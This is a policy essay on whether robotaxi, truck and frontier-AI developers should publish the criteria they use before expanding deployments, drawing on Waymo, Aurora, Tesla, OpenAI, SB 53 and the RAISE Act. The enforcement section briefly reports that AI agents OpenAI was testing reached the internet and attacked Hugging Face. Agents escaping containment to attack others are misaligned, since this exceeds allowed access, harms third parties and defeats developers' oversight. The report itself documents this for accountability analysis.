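# Publishing the criteria for expanding an AI deployment, or keeping them internal

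## What expansion criteria are and what it means to publish them

An expansion criterion is a condition that a developer says must hold before it extends the deployment of an automated system to new places, operating conditions, users or capabilities. Companies that run robotaxis and driverless trucks use such criteria, as do developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These companies expand in steps, and at each step someone inside the company decides whether the system is ready, usually using criteria the company wrote. People disagree about whether companies should make the criteria public before applying them, partly because "public" can mean anything from a sentence in a blog post to a full set of test results.

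### How a deployment widens

In January 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 100 cars serving riders across 79 square miles of Los Angeles but did not yet take them on freeways, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Waymo then drove its own employees and guests on freeways in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. In November 2025 it opened freeway trips to some public riders in those three areas, starting with people who had opted in to new features. It declined to give a timeline for other markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). Waymo's announcement, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), cited millions of freeway miles, "comprehensive testing" and work with safety officials, but gave no figure that the cars had to reach before the expansion.

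The next kind of step was adding a new city. On 8 July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said the company was about to remove the human specialist from behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with employees as the first passengers. By early September, Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in three of those cities, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. On 14 October, it opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app, according to another *From the road* (2026) post. Waymo also needed outside approval to offer rides in San Diego and Sacramento, which it announced in August that it had received, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026).

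OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in a similar way, though much faster. On 26 June 2026 it gave them to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the US government. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the flagship model, and Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos 5 to a small group in the same period. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), promised general availability "in the coming weeks". It said OpenAI hoped to learn from the preview whether its safeguards held back misuse and whether legitimate users could still get ordinary work done. It did not say what findings would be good enough. Thirteen days later OpenAI opened the models to all its customers, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

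### Criteria, thresholds and the documents that hold them

Safety engineers distinguish a criterion from the value that satisfies it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out Waymo's method, using terms from international standards. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is the "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". More simply, a threshold is the value or finding at which a criterion counts as met or failed. For example, "the car should seldom stop in a live traffic lane" is a criterion, and "no more than once in 100,000 miles" is a threshold for it.

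For automated vehicles, much of the expansion is in the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends a vehicle to operate. Adding freeways enlarges the ODD, but a company can also expand without changing it, by putting more cars on the same streets. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a review that covers the vehicle, the ODD, the locations and the size of the deployment together. Size matters because a rate of awkward stops that residents barely notice with 100 cars may be a nuisance with several thousand.

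The developer may set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument covers only that use, so a good safety case for surface streets doesn't establish whether a car can safely handle a closed freeway lane at 65 miles an hour.

AI developers have a different document, the frontier safety framework, which explains how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for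 biology, for instance, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Most companies describe such thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks.

Reaching a safety target counts in favour of expanding a robotaxi service, whereas an AI developer whose model reaches a capability threshold has to show that its safeguards are strong enough before it goes on. The expansion criterion for a model is therefore met if either the model is below the threshold or the safeguards are strong enough.

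A reader who knew only OpenAI's capability threshold could not have predicted how it would roll out either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra in 2026. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but the model still went through a government-approved preview. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first model to reach that threshold, and OpenAI released it anyway, after slowing the launch to add safety tests. A limited set of organisations got it first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days" and the strongest cyber capabilities reserved for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

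### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to add freeway driving and worries about cars that stop in a live lane for no good reason. (The example is invented, but it resembles one of the twelve criteria that Waymo published in 2025 without their targets.) The company decides to carry public riders on freeways only if its cars, with employees as passengers, have made no more than five unjustified stops in their latest 500,000 driverless freeway miles. It can disclose this criterion to the public at any of five levels.

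| Level | What the developer discloses | What it might publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That a review exists | "We complete a safety review before adding freeways." |
| 2 | The topics | "The review covers collisions, construction zones and stops in traffic." |
| 3 | The metrics | "We count unjustified stops in a live lane per freeway mile, on employee trips." |
| 4 | The thresholds | "We allow five such stops in the latest 500,000 miles." |
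| 5 | The results and the decision | "We counted four stops and approved freeway trips in one city." |

At the first level, an outsider can check almost nothing, because any review at all would make the company's statement true. If the company skipped the review altogether, that might come out through a former employee or a court case.

A list of topics lets an informed reader look for gaps. If the company had left out construction zones, a highway engineer could have pointed this out before the first trip.

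Once the engineer knows the metric, they can argue about whether it measures the right thing. For example, employee trips may avoid the worst hours, and "unjustified" needs a definition because the car's maker may consider a stop for a plastic bag justified. But the engineer still cannot tell how many unjustified stops the company would accept.

The fourth level gives an outsider enough detail to calculate, before the test begins, how often a fleet that exceeds the threshold rate would still pass. If stops occur independently and at a steady rate, their number over a fixed distance follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A fleet with a true rate of 1.5 stops per 100,000 miles, 50% above the threshold, would average 7.5 stops in 500,000 miles. It would still make five or fewer, and pass, about 24% of the time. At twice the threshold rate, it would pass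 about 7% of the time. An outsider who knows this can ask for a longer test or a lower limit. The outsider can also compare the limit with the record of human drivers or with a competitor's limit, and can notice if it changes.

With the results, an outsider can check that the approval followed the rule, since four stops is fewer than five. But four stops are weak evidence of the true rate. Under the same Poisson model, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to about 2 per 100,000 miles, and the upper end is double the threshold. The outsider also can't tell from the results whether the company counted correctly, because someone would have to see the driving logs to check that.

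Companies do not always move through these levels in order, and one company can be at different levels for different decisions. Waymo's November 2025 announcement on freeways is between the first level and the second because it gives a mileage figure, which is a kind of result, but no threshold to compare it with. OpenAI's June 2026 post reaches the fifth level on one point. The company had published its "Critical" threshold, and it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI stayed at the second level on the move from partners to all customers.

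### When, to whom, and with what history

Advance publication means making a criterion public before the decision it governs. The order matters because a developer that already has its results can choose a threshold to suit them. If a developer counts four incidents and then announces a limit of five, for example, outsiders can't tell whether it had that limit in mind all along.

Criteria are internal if only the developer knows them, or if it shares them only with a regulator or auditor who must keep them confidential. OpenAI showed the US government its release plans and the abilities of GPT-5.6 before the June launch. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model to clear a government access process. Officials may have known much about the release that customers did not. Even if a threshold is secret, a regulator who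 knows it and has the driving logs can check more than a newspaper reader who has only a published threshold.

A quiet revision, which the developer neither announces nor records in the document's list of changes, can undo much of the value of publishing. If the robotaxi company raises its limit from five stops to ten and overwrites the web page, a new reader sees no sign that the threshold was once stricter. Frameworks do change, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve.

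### Disclosure is not commitment

A company can hold itself to an expansion criterion without publishing it. Waymo gave an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in July. In six events in April, its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. An internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.

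Waymo began to resume freeway operations 37 days later, on 25 June, and public riders started to get freeway trips back on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). By Waymo's account, a condition set by its own committee kept its cars off freeways for more than five weeks. No one outside the company knows what would have counted as "addressed". Waymo's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, cited software updates "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones" but gave no measure of the improvement.

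A published criterion may not be binding. METR quotes xAI as saying that its framework outlines thresholds and procedures it "may utilize". OpenAI states more firmly that it does not deploy models that reach its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But a company that wrote its framework voluntarily can also rewrite it, unless a law, a licence or a contract prevents it. Following a framework and publishing it are separate acts, and a developer could do either without the other. California's Senate Bill 53 lists both as duties of a large frontier developer, which must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework.

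### A test the candidate sets and marks

This matters more because the company that wants to expand also writes the criteria. In the freeway example, one company sets the limit of five, decides which stops were unjustified, chooses which trips count, and earns fares if it concludes that the criteria are met. Each choice may be honest and still favor expansion. Waymo's freeway launch put it in a better position to compete with ride-hailing companies and taxis, according to Insurance Journal. OpenAI complained that the government's preview process kept its best tools from the people who needed them.

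In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the concern that developers build safety cases after the fact and include only favourable evidence. They offer publication of Waymo's method as part of the answer. Developers also have their own reasons for caution, since crashes and recalls are expensive, and Waymo's own committee took its cars off the freeways. But an outsider who sees only the approvals cannot tell whether a company has done well through care or luck.

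There are three main positions on whether developers should publish their expansion criteria. Supporters of advance publication want developers to publish their criteria and thresholds before each decision, so that outsiders can hold them to what they wrote. Others would keep the criteria internal, or at most share them in confidence with a regulator or auditor, so that developers can set demanding criteria and revise them as they learn. A third group takes a middle position and wants developers to publish their methods and findings without committing to thresholds in advance.

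## The case for publishing criteria before they are applied

Supporters of advance publication argue that a developer has more reason to wait if people would see it expand before meeting its criteria. They do not ask the public to take over the decision to expand.

METR made this argument for AI in 2023, when it set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy. It wanted developers to state in advance what level of capability their safeguards could handle and what they would do if a model exceeded that level. It also wanted outsiders to be able to notice when a developer wasn't following its policy. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, uses thresholds similarly in safety cases. If a rate measured on the road crosses its threshold, a claim in the safety case has failed. A company can use such thresholds privately, but publishing them lets other people see the failure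 too.

California's legislators gave a more general reason when they required large AI developers to publish their frameworks. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with the finding that transparency "can also advance accountability, competition, and public trust". The legislators also found that the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and that government bodies then check what the companies say about those practices.

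Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that a developer need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The developer may even change the plan as it goes. Johnston thinks this leaves a company with little excuse for breaking its plan.

### How publication is supposed to work

Suppose the robotaxi company with a limit of five unjustified stops counts eight. If the company has published its limit, everyone who learns the count knows it failed. If the limit is private, managers can decide that eight is acceptable, that three of the stops were justified after all, or that hard braking is a better measure of safety. They may sincerely believe it, and nobody outside the company will know that it once had a different rule.

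Choosing the test after seeing the results makes it much easier to pass. A fleet whose true rate of stops is 50% above the limit has about a 24% chance of passing this one test by luck. If the company runs four independent tests of the same difficulty and chooses afterwards which one counts, the fleet has about a 67% chance of passing at least one.

A public criterion also helps employees who think the system isn't ready. Without a written criterion, an engineer has to win the argument on judgement alone against colleagues responsible for the launch date. An internal criterion gives the engineer something to point to, but managers can rewrite it in the same meeting. If the company has published it, managers have to explain any change to customers and regulators, or take the risk of ignoring the criterion.

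Outsiders can use the criterion in much the same way. A city official who doesn't know the limit has to judge the company by its crashes, which come after the expansion. Publishing the limit also makes leaks more useful. A former employee's statement that the cars made eight stops means little to a reporter who doesn't know that the company had allowed five.

The case for publishing criteria in advance depends on the criteria being definite. Waymo's 2026 condition for returning to freeways was that it had "addressed" the root causes. Even if Waymo had published that condition, its engineers and the public would have had little to hold the company to.

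### When keeping to the criterion pays

The argument needs a departure to cost the developer more than it gains. Let *G* be the gain from expanding before the criterion is met, after subtracting the crashes and recalls the developer expects as a result. Let *L* be the loss if people catch the departure, and *p* the chance that they do. A developer that cares only about money keeps to its criterion when

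*p* × *L* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* / *L*.

Suppose that expanding six months early would bring in $40 million, and that getting caught would cost $300 million in lost customers, suspended permits and legal bills. The developer keeps to its criterion if the chance of getting caught is above 40/300, or about 13%. This assumes that it keeps the $40 million even if it is caught. If it would lose that too, the threshold falls to about 12%.

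Publication can raise both *p* and *L*. Suppose that outsiders have a 3% chance of learning about a departure from an internal criterion, because they would need a leak to know that the criterion existed. The expected loss is $9 million, and expanding early pays. If publication raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $60 million and waiting pays. The loss itself may also grow, since the company has broken a public promise instead of using its private discretion. (These figures are invented. Nobody has measured the chance for a real developer, and what matters is the chance that its executives believe in.)

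The condition is hardest to meet when competition is intense. If expanding first would win a market worth $150 million, the same developer needs to expect a 50% chance of being caught. A small fine does almost nothing by itself, because a $1 million penalty cannot offset a $40 million gain even if the developer is certain to pay it.

A developer can also avoid breaking its criterion by loosening it first. If loosening it would cost $20 million in goodwill because of criticism, a developer with $40 million to gain will revise the criterion, expand, and truthfully say that it complied. So publication restrains a developer only if loosening a criterion under pressure would also cost more than the developer would gain by expanding. That is why supporters want developers to publish and explain their revisions.

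### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, came close to doing what supporters of publication ask. Before its first driverless launch, it published the structure of its safety case, a score for its progress, and a promise not to launch until the case was complete.

Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* sets out the structure of the company's safety case. The top-level claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims below it fall into five categories. Three cover whether the technology is proficient, fail-safe and resilient, and two cover whether the company is trustworthy and continuously improving. Aurora's staff close the individual claims in these categories one at a time. They first write a "definition of done", which says what evidence the claim needs. Teams then collect the evidence from road driving,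 simulation and engineering work. Employees called Safety Case Leads assess it and can ask for more, and the claim is closed once they are satisfied.

The Autonomy Readiness Measure was a weighted percentage of how complete the claims in Aurora's safety case were, and at 100% the case was closed. Aurora promised, "We will not launch driverless operations until our safety case is closed." That promise made the measure a criterion for expansion, with a threshold of 100%, and Aurora published it before deciding whether to launch.

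Aurora's score was 93% in January 2024 and 97% at the end of October. The company had planned to start hauling freight without drivers by the end of that year, but it moved the launch to April 2025. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, said the remaining obstacles were mainly some parts of driving on surface streets and some kinds of freeway construction, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024). An investor who had followed the score could have predicted the delay, because the score had risen four points in about nine months and at that pace would not have reached 100% until late May 2025.

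Aurora finished a little faster than that. The score reached 99% in January 2025 and then 100%. At the end of April, the company began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston. Aurora (2025) announced on 1 May that it had closed its safety case before the launch and that its trucks had driven more than 1,200 miles without a driver. It had also briefed federal and Texas agencies, including NHTSA, on the system's readiness.

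Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for an observer because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer would not drive and that the truck did not need one to operate safely.

Outsiders could check that Aurora made its promise before the launch, postponed the launch while the score was below 100%, and reported a closed safety case when it went ahead. They could also look for gaps in the published structure and ask Urmson what was missing from the last 3%.

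Readers could not check the score. Aurora published a threshold and results for the total, but only the topics for most of what went into it. *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* does not give the number of claims, their weights or the definitions of done. When the score rose from 97% to 99%, Aurora might have solved a hard problem with construction zones, or its staff might have decided to accept less evidence. Aurora's employees wrote the definitions, gathered the evidence and assessed it, and its leaders made the final decision. Aurora also reported that its system, when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, would have avoided every fatal collision the company had simulated from the launch highway, but readers could not rerun those simulations.

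PACCAR knew the vehicle well, and it wanted a precaution that Aurora, with a score of 100%, had not taken. Someone who followed only the score would not have expected this disagreement. But a truck maker has its own liability to consider, so PACCAR's request doesn't show that the safety case was wrong.

Aurora's delay is weaker evidence for deterrence than it may seem. Urmson told investors that the later date would have a "negligible financial impact", and the company planned to begin with only about ten trucks. Aurora had little to gain from launching early, so even a slight chance of being caught could have outweighed the benefit. It might have waited even if it had never published a score.

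### What SB 53 requires

California has required the largest AI developers to make a promise similar to the one Aurora made voluntarily. The main duties in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

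The framework that such a company must publish and follow has to describe, among other things, how the company:

- defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- applies safeguards in response to those assessments
- reviews the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
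- updates the framework itself.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. A company's criteria for expanding access to a model from trusted partners to all customers may have nothing to do with these risks, in which case the company can keep the criteria internal.

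The legislature let the companies decide what their thresholds contain. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the final votes. One developer can publish a numerical limit and another a loosely worded description, and both may comply.

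SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, or before, summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Readers can compare this summary with the public criteria in the framework. The developer sends its assessments of risks from models it uses only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

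If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This makes it unlawful to keep such a change quiet. But the 30 days run from the change, so the wording appears to let a developer loosen a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish its justification afterwards. A full release can take less than 30 days. In 2026 OpenAI took only 13 days to move GPT-5.6 from a small preview to all its customers.

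Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It protects employees who work on critical safety incidents when they report the company to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe it has violated the law. This protection may do more than any other provision to raise the chance that a violation is detected, because these employees are likely to know both the published threshold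 and the unpublished results.

The penalties do much less to deter violations. Only the Attorney General can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalties would outweigh a gain of $40 million only if the state were certain to win the maximum for more than 40 violations, and the law does not explain how to count violations. Any real deterrence has to come from damage to the developer's reputation, other lawsuits or action by other regulators.

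Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. The last two changes made violations less likely to be caught. SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

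### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a ban that California's SB 53 does not contain. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the original article with one much closer to SB 53.

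| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same revenue threshold |
| Duty on frameworks | Write, implement, publish and comply | Implement, publish and adhere |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
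| Who can add detail | Mainly the legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reduced penalties do not meet the deterrence condition, for the same reason California's do not.

New York's new office could matter more than the fines. According to BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill, the office can make rules, and large developers will have to file disclosure statements with it and pay its running costs. If it uses its rules to ask for more precise frameworks, outsiders will more easily recognise when a developer departs from its framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks, transparency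 and incident reporting for frontier models.

### Enforcement and federal preemption

In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

In a more serious incident that July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and legislators had narrowed some of them when they amended the bill. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI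 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

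If the state wins on the second allegation, public statements about safety will carry legal liability well beyond SB 53's fines, which would strengthen the case for publication. But by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which did not need a published framework to raise the alarm.

The federal government may replace the state laws before anyone has tested them fully. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic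 risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), so some duty to publish would survive. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported one. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

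## The case for keeping criteria internal

California's SB 53 lets AI developers redact trade secrets from the frameworks they must publish. People who would keep expansion criteria internal think most of the useful detail in those criteria deserves the same protection. They argue that a company spends years and a great deal of money learning where to set its limits, and that a rival could read the published result in a minute. They also argue that a regulator with a self-driving car's logs can judge those limits better than the public can. Finally, they expect a company to be more candid when it writes only for its own staff and a regulator. An engineer who knows that a memo on the car's failures in fog will reach reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers may write it more vaguely or not write it at all.

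### What a rival could learn

The robotaxi company's internal criterion for freeways would probably contain more than its limit of five unjustified stops. An invented version might have these parts:

| Part | What the company might write | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions and places | "Freeways in San Antonio, day and night, except in heavy rain" | Where to expect competition |
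| Dates | "Decision in March, first riders in April" | How long it has to respond |
| Test method | "Employee trips, plus 400 simulated lane closures built from our logs" | How to find the same faults more cheaply |
| Threshold | "Five unjustified stops in 500,000 miles" | Roughly how well the cars drive |
| Known weakness | "Cars still misread cones on curved ramps at night" | Where the cars fail |

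Companies often disclose where they plan to expand. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state agency that licenses its passenger service, includes maps of the area where Waymo meant to operate. It also describes the operational design domain, which covers all speed limits, all hours, freeways and rural roads, rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo filed the letter in January and the CPUC approved it in August, so competitors had more than six months' notice of its plans for San Diego and Sacramento.

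Dates are more sensitive before a company announces them, because a rival could use the time to rent depots or sign a contract with the airport. But a criterion is a condition that has to be met before an expansion, and it doesn't need to include a date.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for test methods. Knowing which metric the company uses is worth little to a rival, but the 400 simulated lane closures may be worth a lot. If cars meet an unusual lane closure once in 100,000 miles, collecting 400 of them takes about 40 million miles of driving. The company could publish the metric and keep the simulations private, but outsiders then couldn't check how good the simulations are.

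Publishing a threshold lets competitors estimate how well the company's cars already drive, because few companies would announce a test they expected to fail. Under the Poisson model, a fleet has a 90% chance of making five or fewer stops in 500,000 miles only if its true rate is about 0.63 stops per 100,000 miles or lower. A competitor with a rate of 2 could conclude that it was well behind. The threshold wouldn't show that competitor how to build a better car, and the estimate goes out of date as the software changes.

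Known weaknesses are the most sensitive part of the criteria and the part the public has most reason to want. Trade secrecy is well justified when a rival might copy what the company learned from its failures, because copying would leave everyone with less reason to pay for learning it. It is poorly justified when the worry is that customers might find out the company's product is worse than they thought and go elsewhere. These two harms are easy to confuse. Tesla's lawyers wrote in 2025 that competitors might "draw speculative conclusions" from crash data about the quality of its driver-assistance technology, which The Drive read as a complaint that the data might put people off buying the cars. With AI models there is another reason for secrecy, unrelated to sales, because a list of the tricks that still defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it.

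In March 2026, a federal court ruled on The Washington Post's request for data that NHTSA held on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the court let NHTSA withhold Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions. It found that NHTSA had not yet justified withholding Tesla's information on operational design domains, because the parties still disputed whether releasing it would cause foreseeable harm. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) gives the same account.

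The distinction makes commercial sense. Tesla had argued, in a passage Newsio quotes, that a competitor with the version numbers could count the crashes under each version and work out Tesla's "rate of progress". The conditions in which a car is meant to drive reveal much less. But since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company no longer has to show "substantial competitive harm" for its information to count as confidential (Bloomberg Law, 2020), so the legal standard doesn't directly measure harm. The agency still has to show some foreseeable harm, and it had not yet done so for operating conditions.

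### Waymo v. California DMV

Waymo argued in court in 2022 for the secrecy of information much closer to an expansion criterion. A year earlier, it had applied to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy driverless cars. It marked its application and its answers to the DMV's follow-up questions as confidential. The DMV issued the permit in September 2021 and told Waymo in October that someone had asked for the file under the state's public records law.

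At the DMV's invitation, Waymo blacked out what it considered trade secrets. The requester received a file with large parts missing, including some of the DMV's own questions, and challenged the redactions. On 20 January 2022, Waymo agreed to release a little more. The DMV said it would have to hand over everything unless a court stopped it, and Waymo sued the next day.

GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret* reports that Waymo wanted to conceal how it would handle emergencies and what it would do if a car drove somewhere it was not supposed to go. The company also wanted to withhold descriptions of crashes and the limits on its cars in San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills. It told the court that this information reflected years of effort and would help competitors. It also predicted "a chilling effect across the industry", because companies would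 hesitate to invest in California if the state had a record of releasing their secrets.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang ordered a temporary halt to the release on 31 January. On 22 February she granted a preliminary injunction, for reasons set out in the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022). She had to weigh Waymo's chance of eventually winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. California law lets the owner of a trade secret withhold it unless this would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Waymo had submitted detailed declarations, and the judge had no evidence of fraud or injustice, so she rated its chance of winning as "very high". As for harm, Waymo said that disclosure would help its competitors, and nobody had told the court of any harm from waiting.

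The DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose the injunction Waymo sought, and the requester never appeared. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) called the requester's absence a key factor in the outcome. No one argued that a description of a crash isn't know-how, or that people who share the road with a driverless car have an interest in how it behaves in an emergency. The judge did not examine each topic to determine whether disclosing it would help a competitor. The injunction was also preliminary, so it rested on her prediction of who would win rather than a final decision.

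The case therefore shows that a company can protect a permit application from disclosure if nobody contests its claims, but it is weak evidence that publication would have hurt Waymo. Later events count against the claim that publishing crash descriptions would have done harm. By 2026 Waymo and its main competitors, except Tesla, were giving NHTSA detailed public accounts of their crashes, and Waymo kept expanding in California and elsewhere.

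### What Tesla told the regulator and what it told the public

In May 2025, shortly before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, NHTSA asked it for almost everything that an expansion criterion could contain. The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) covered:

- where Tesla expected to operate at the start, after 12 months and after 24 months
- the limits of the operational design domain
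- how well the system had to drive before Tesla would use it with supervision, and without
- whether Tesla used a safety case, and who made the final decision
- how Tesla set its thresholds, approved changes to them and decided that it had breached one.

Tesla had to answer. Under federal law, failing to respond fully can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. People who favour confidential review have this power to compel answers in mind.

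Tesla replied just before its robotaxi launch and marked every file confidential, according to Zafar's *Tesla Says Confidential Robotaxi Information Could “Smear” Its “Brand”*. It said competitors could use the information to improve and test their own systems, and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* reports that in July NHTSA asked about the size of the fleet, plans for a public launch and the use of remote operators. Tesla claimed confidentiality for its whole reply to those questions, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

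In another investigation that April, Tesla's lawyer Casey Blaine had asked NHTSA to keep a submission confidential "in perpetuity". Competition alone can hardly justify keeping a threshold secret forever, since a rival in 2035 will learn very little from the standard a car met in 2025. A company that worried only about rivals could publish its old criteria after a year or two.

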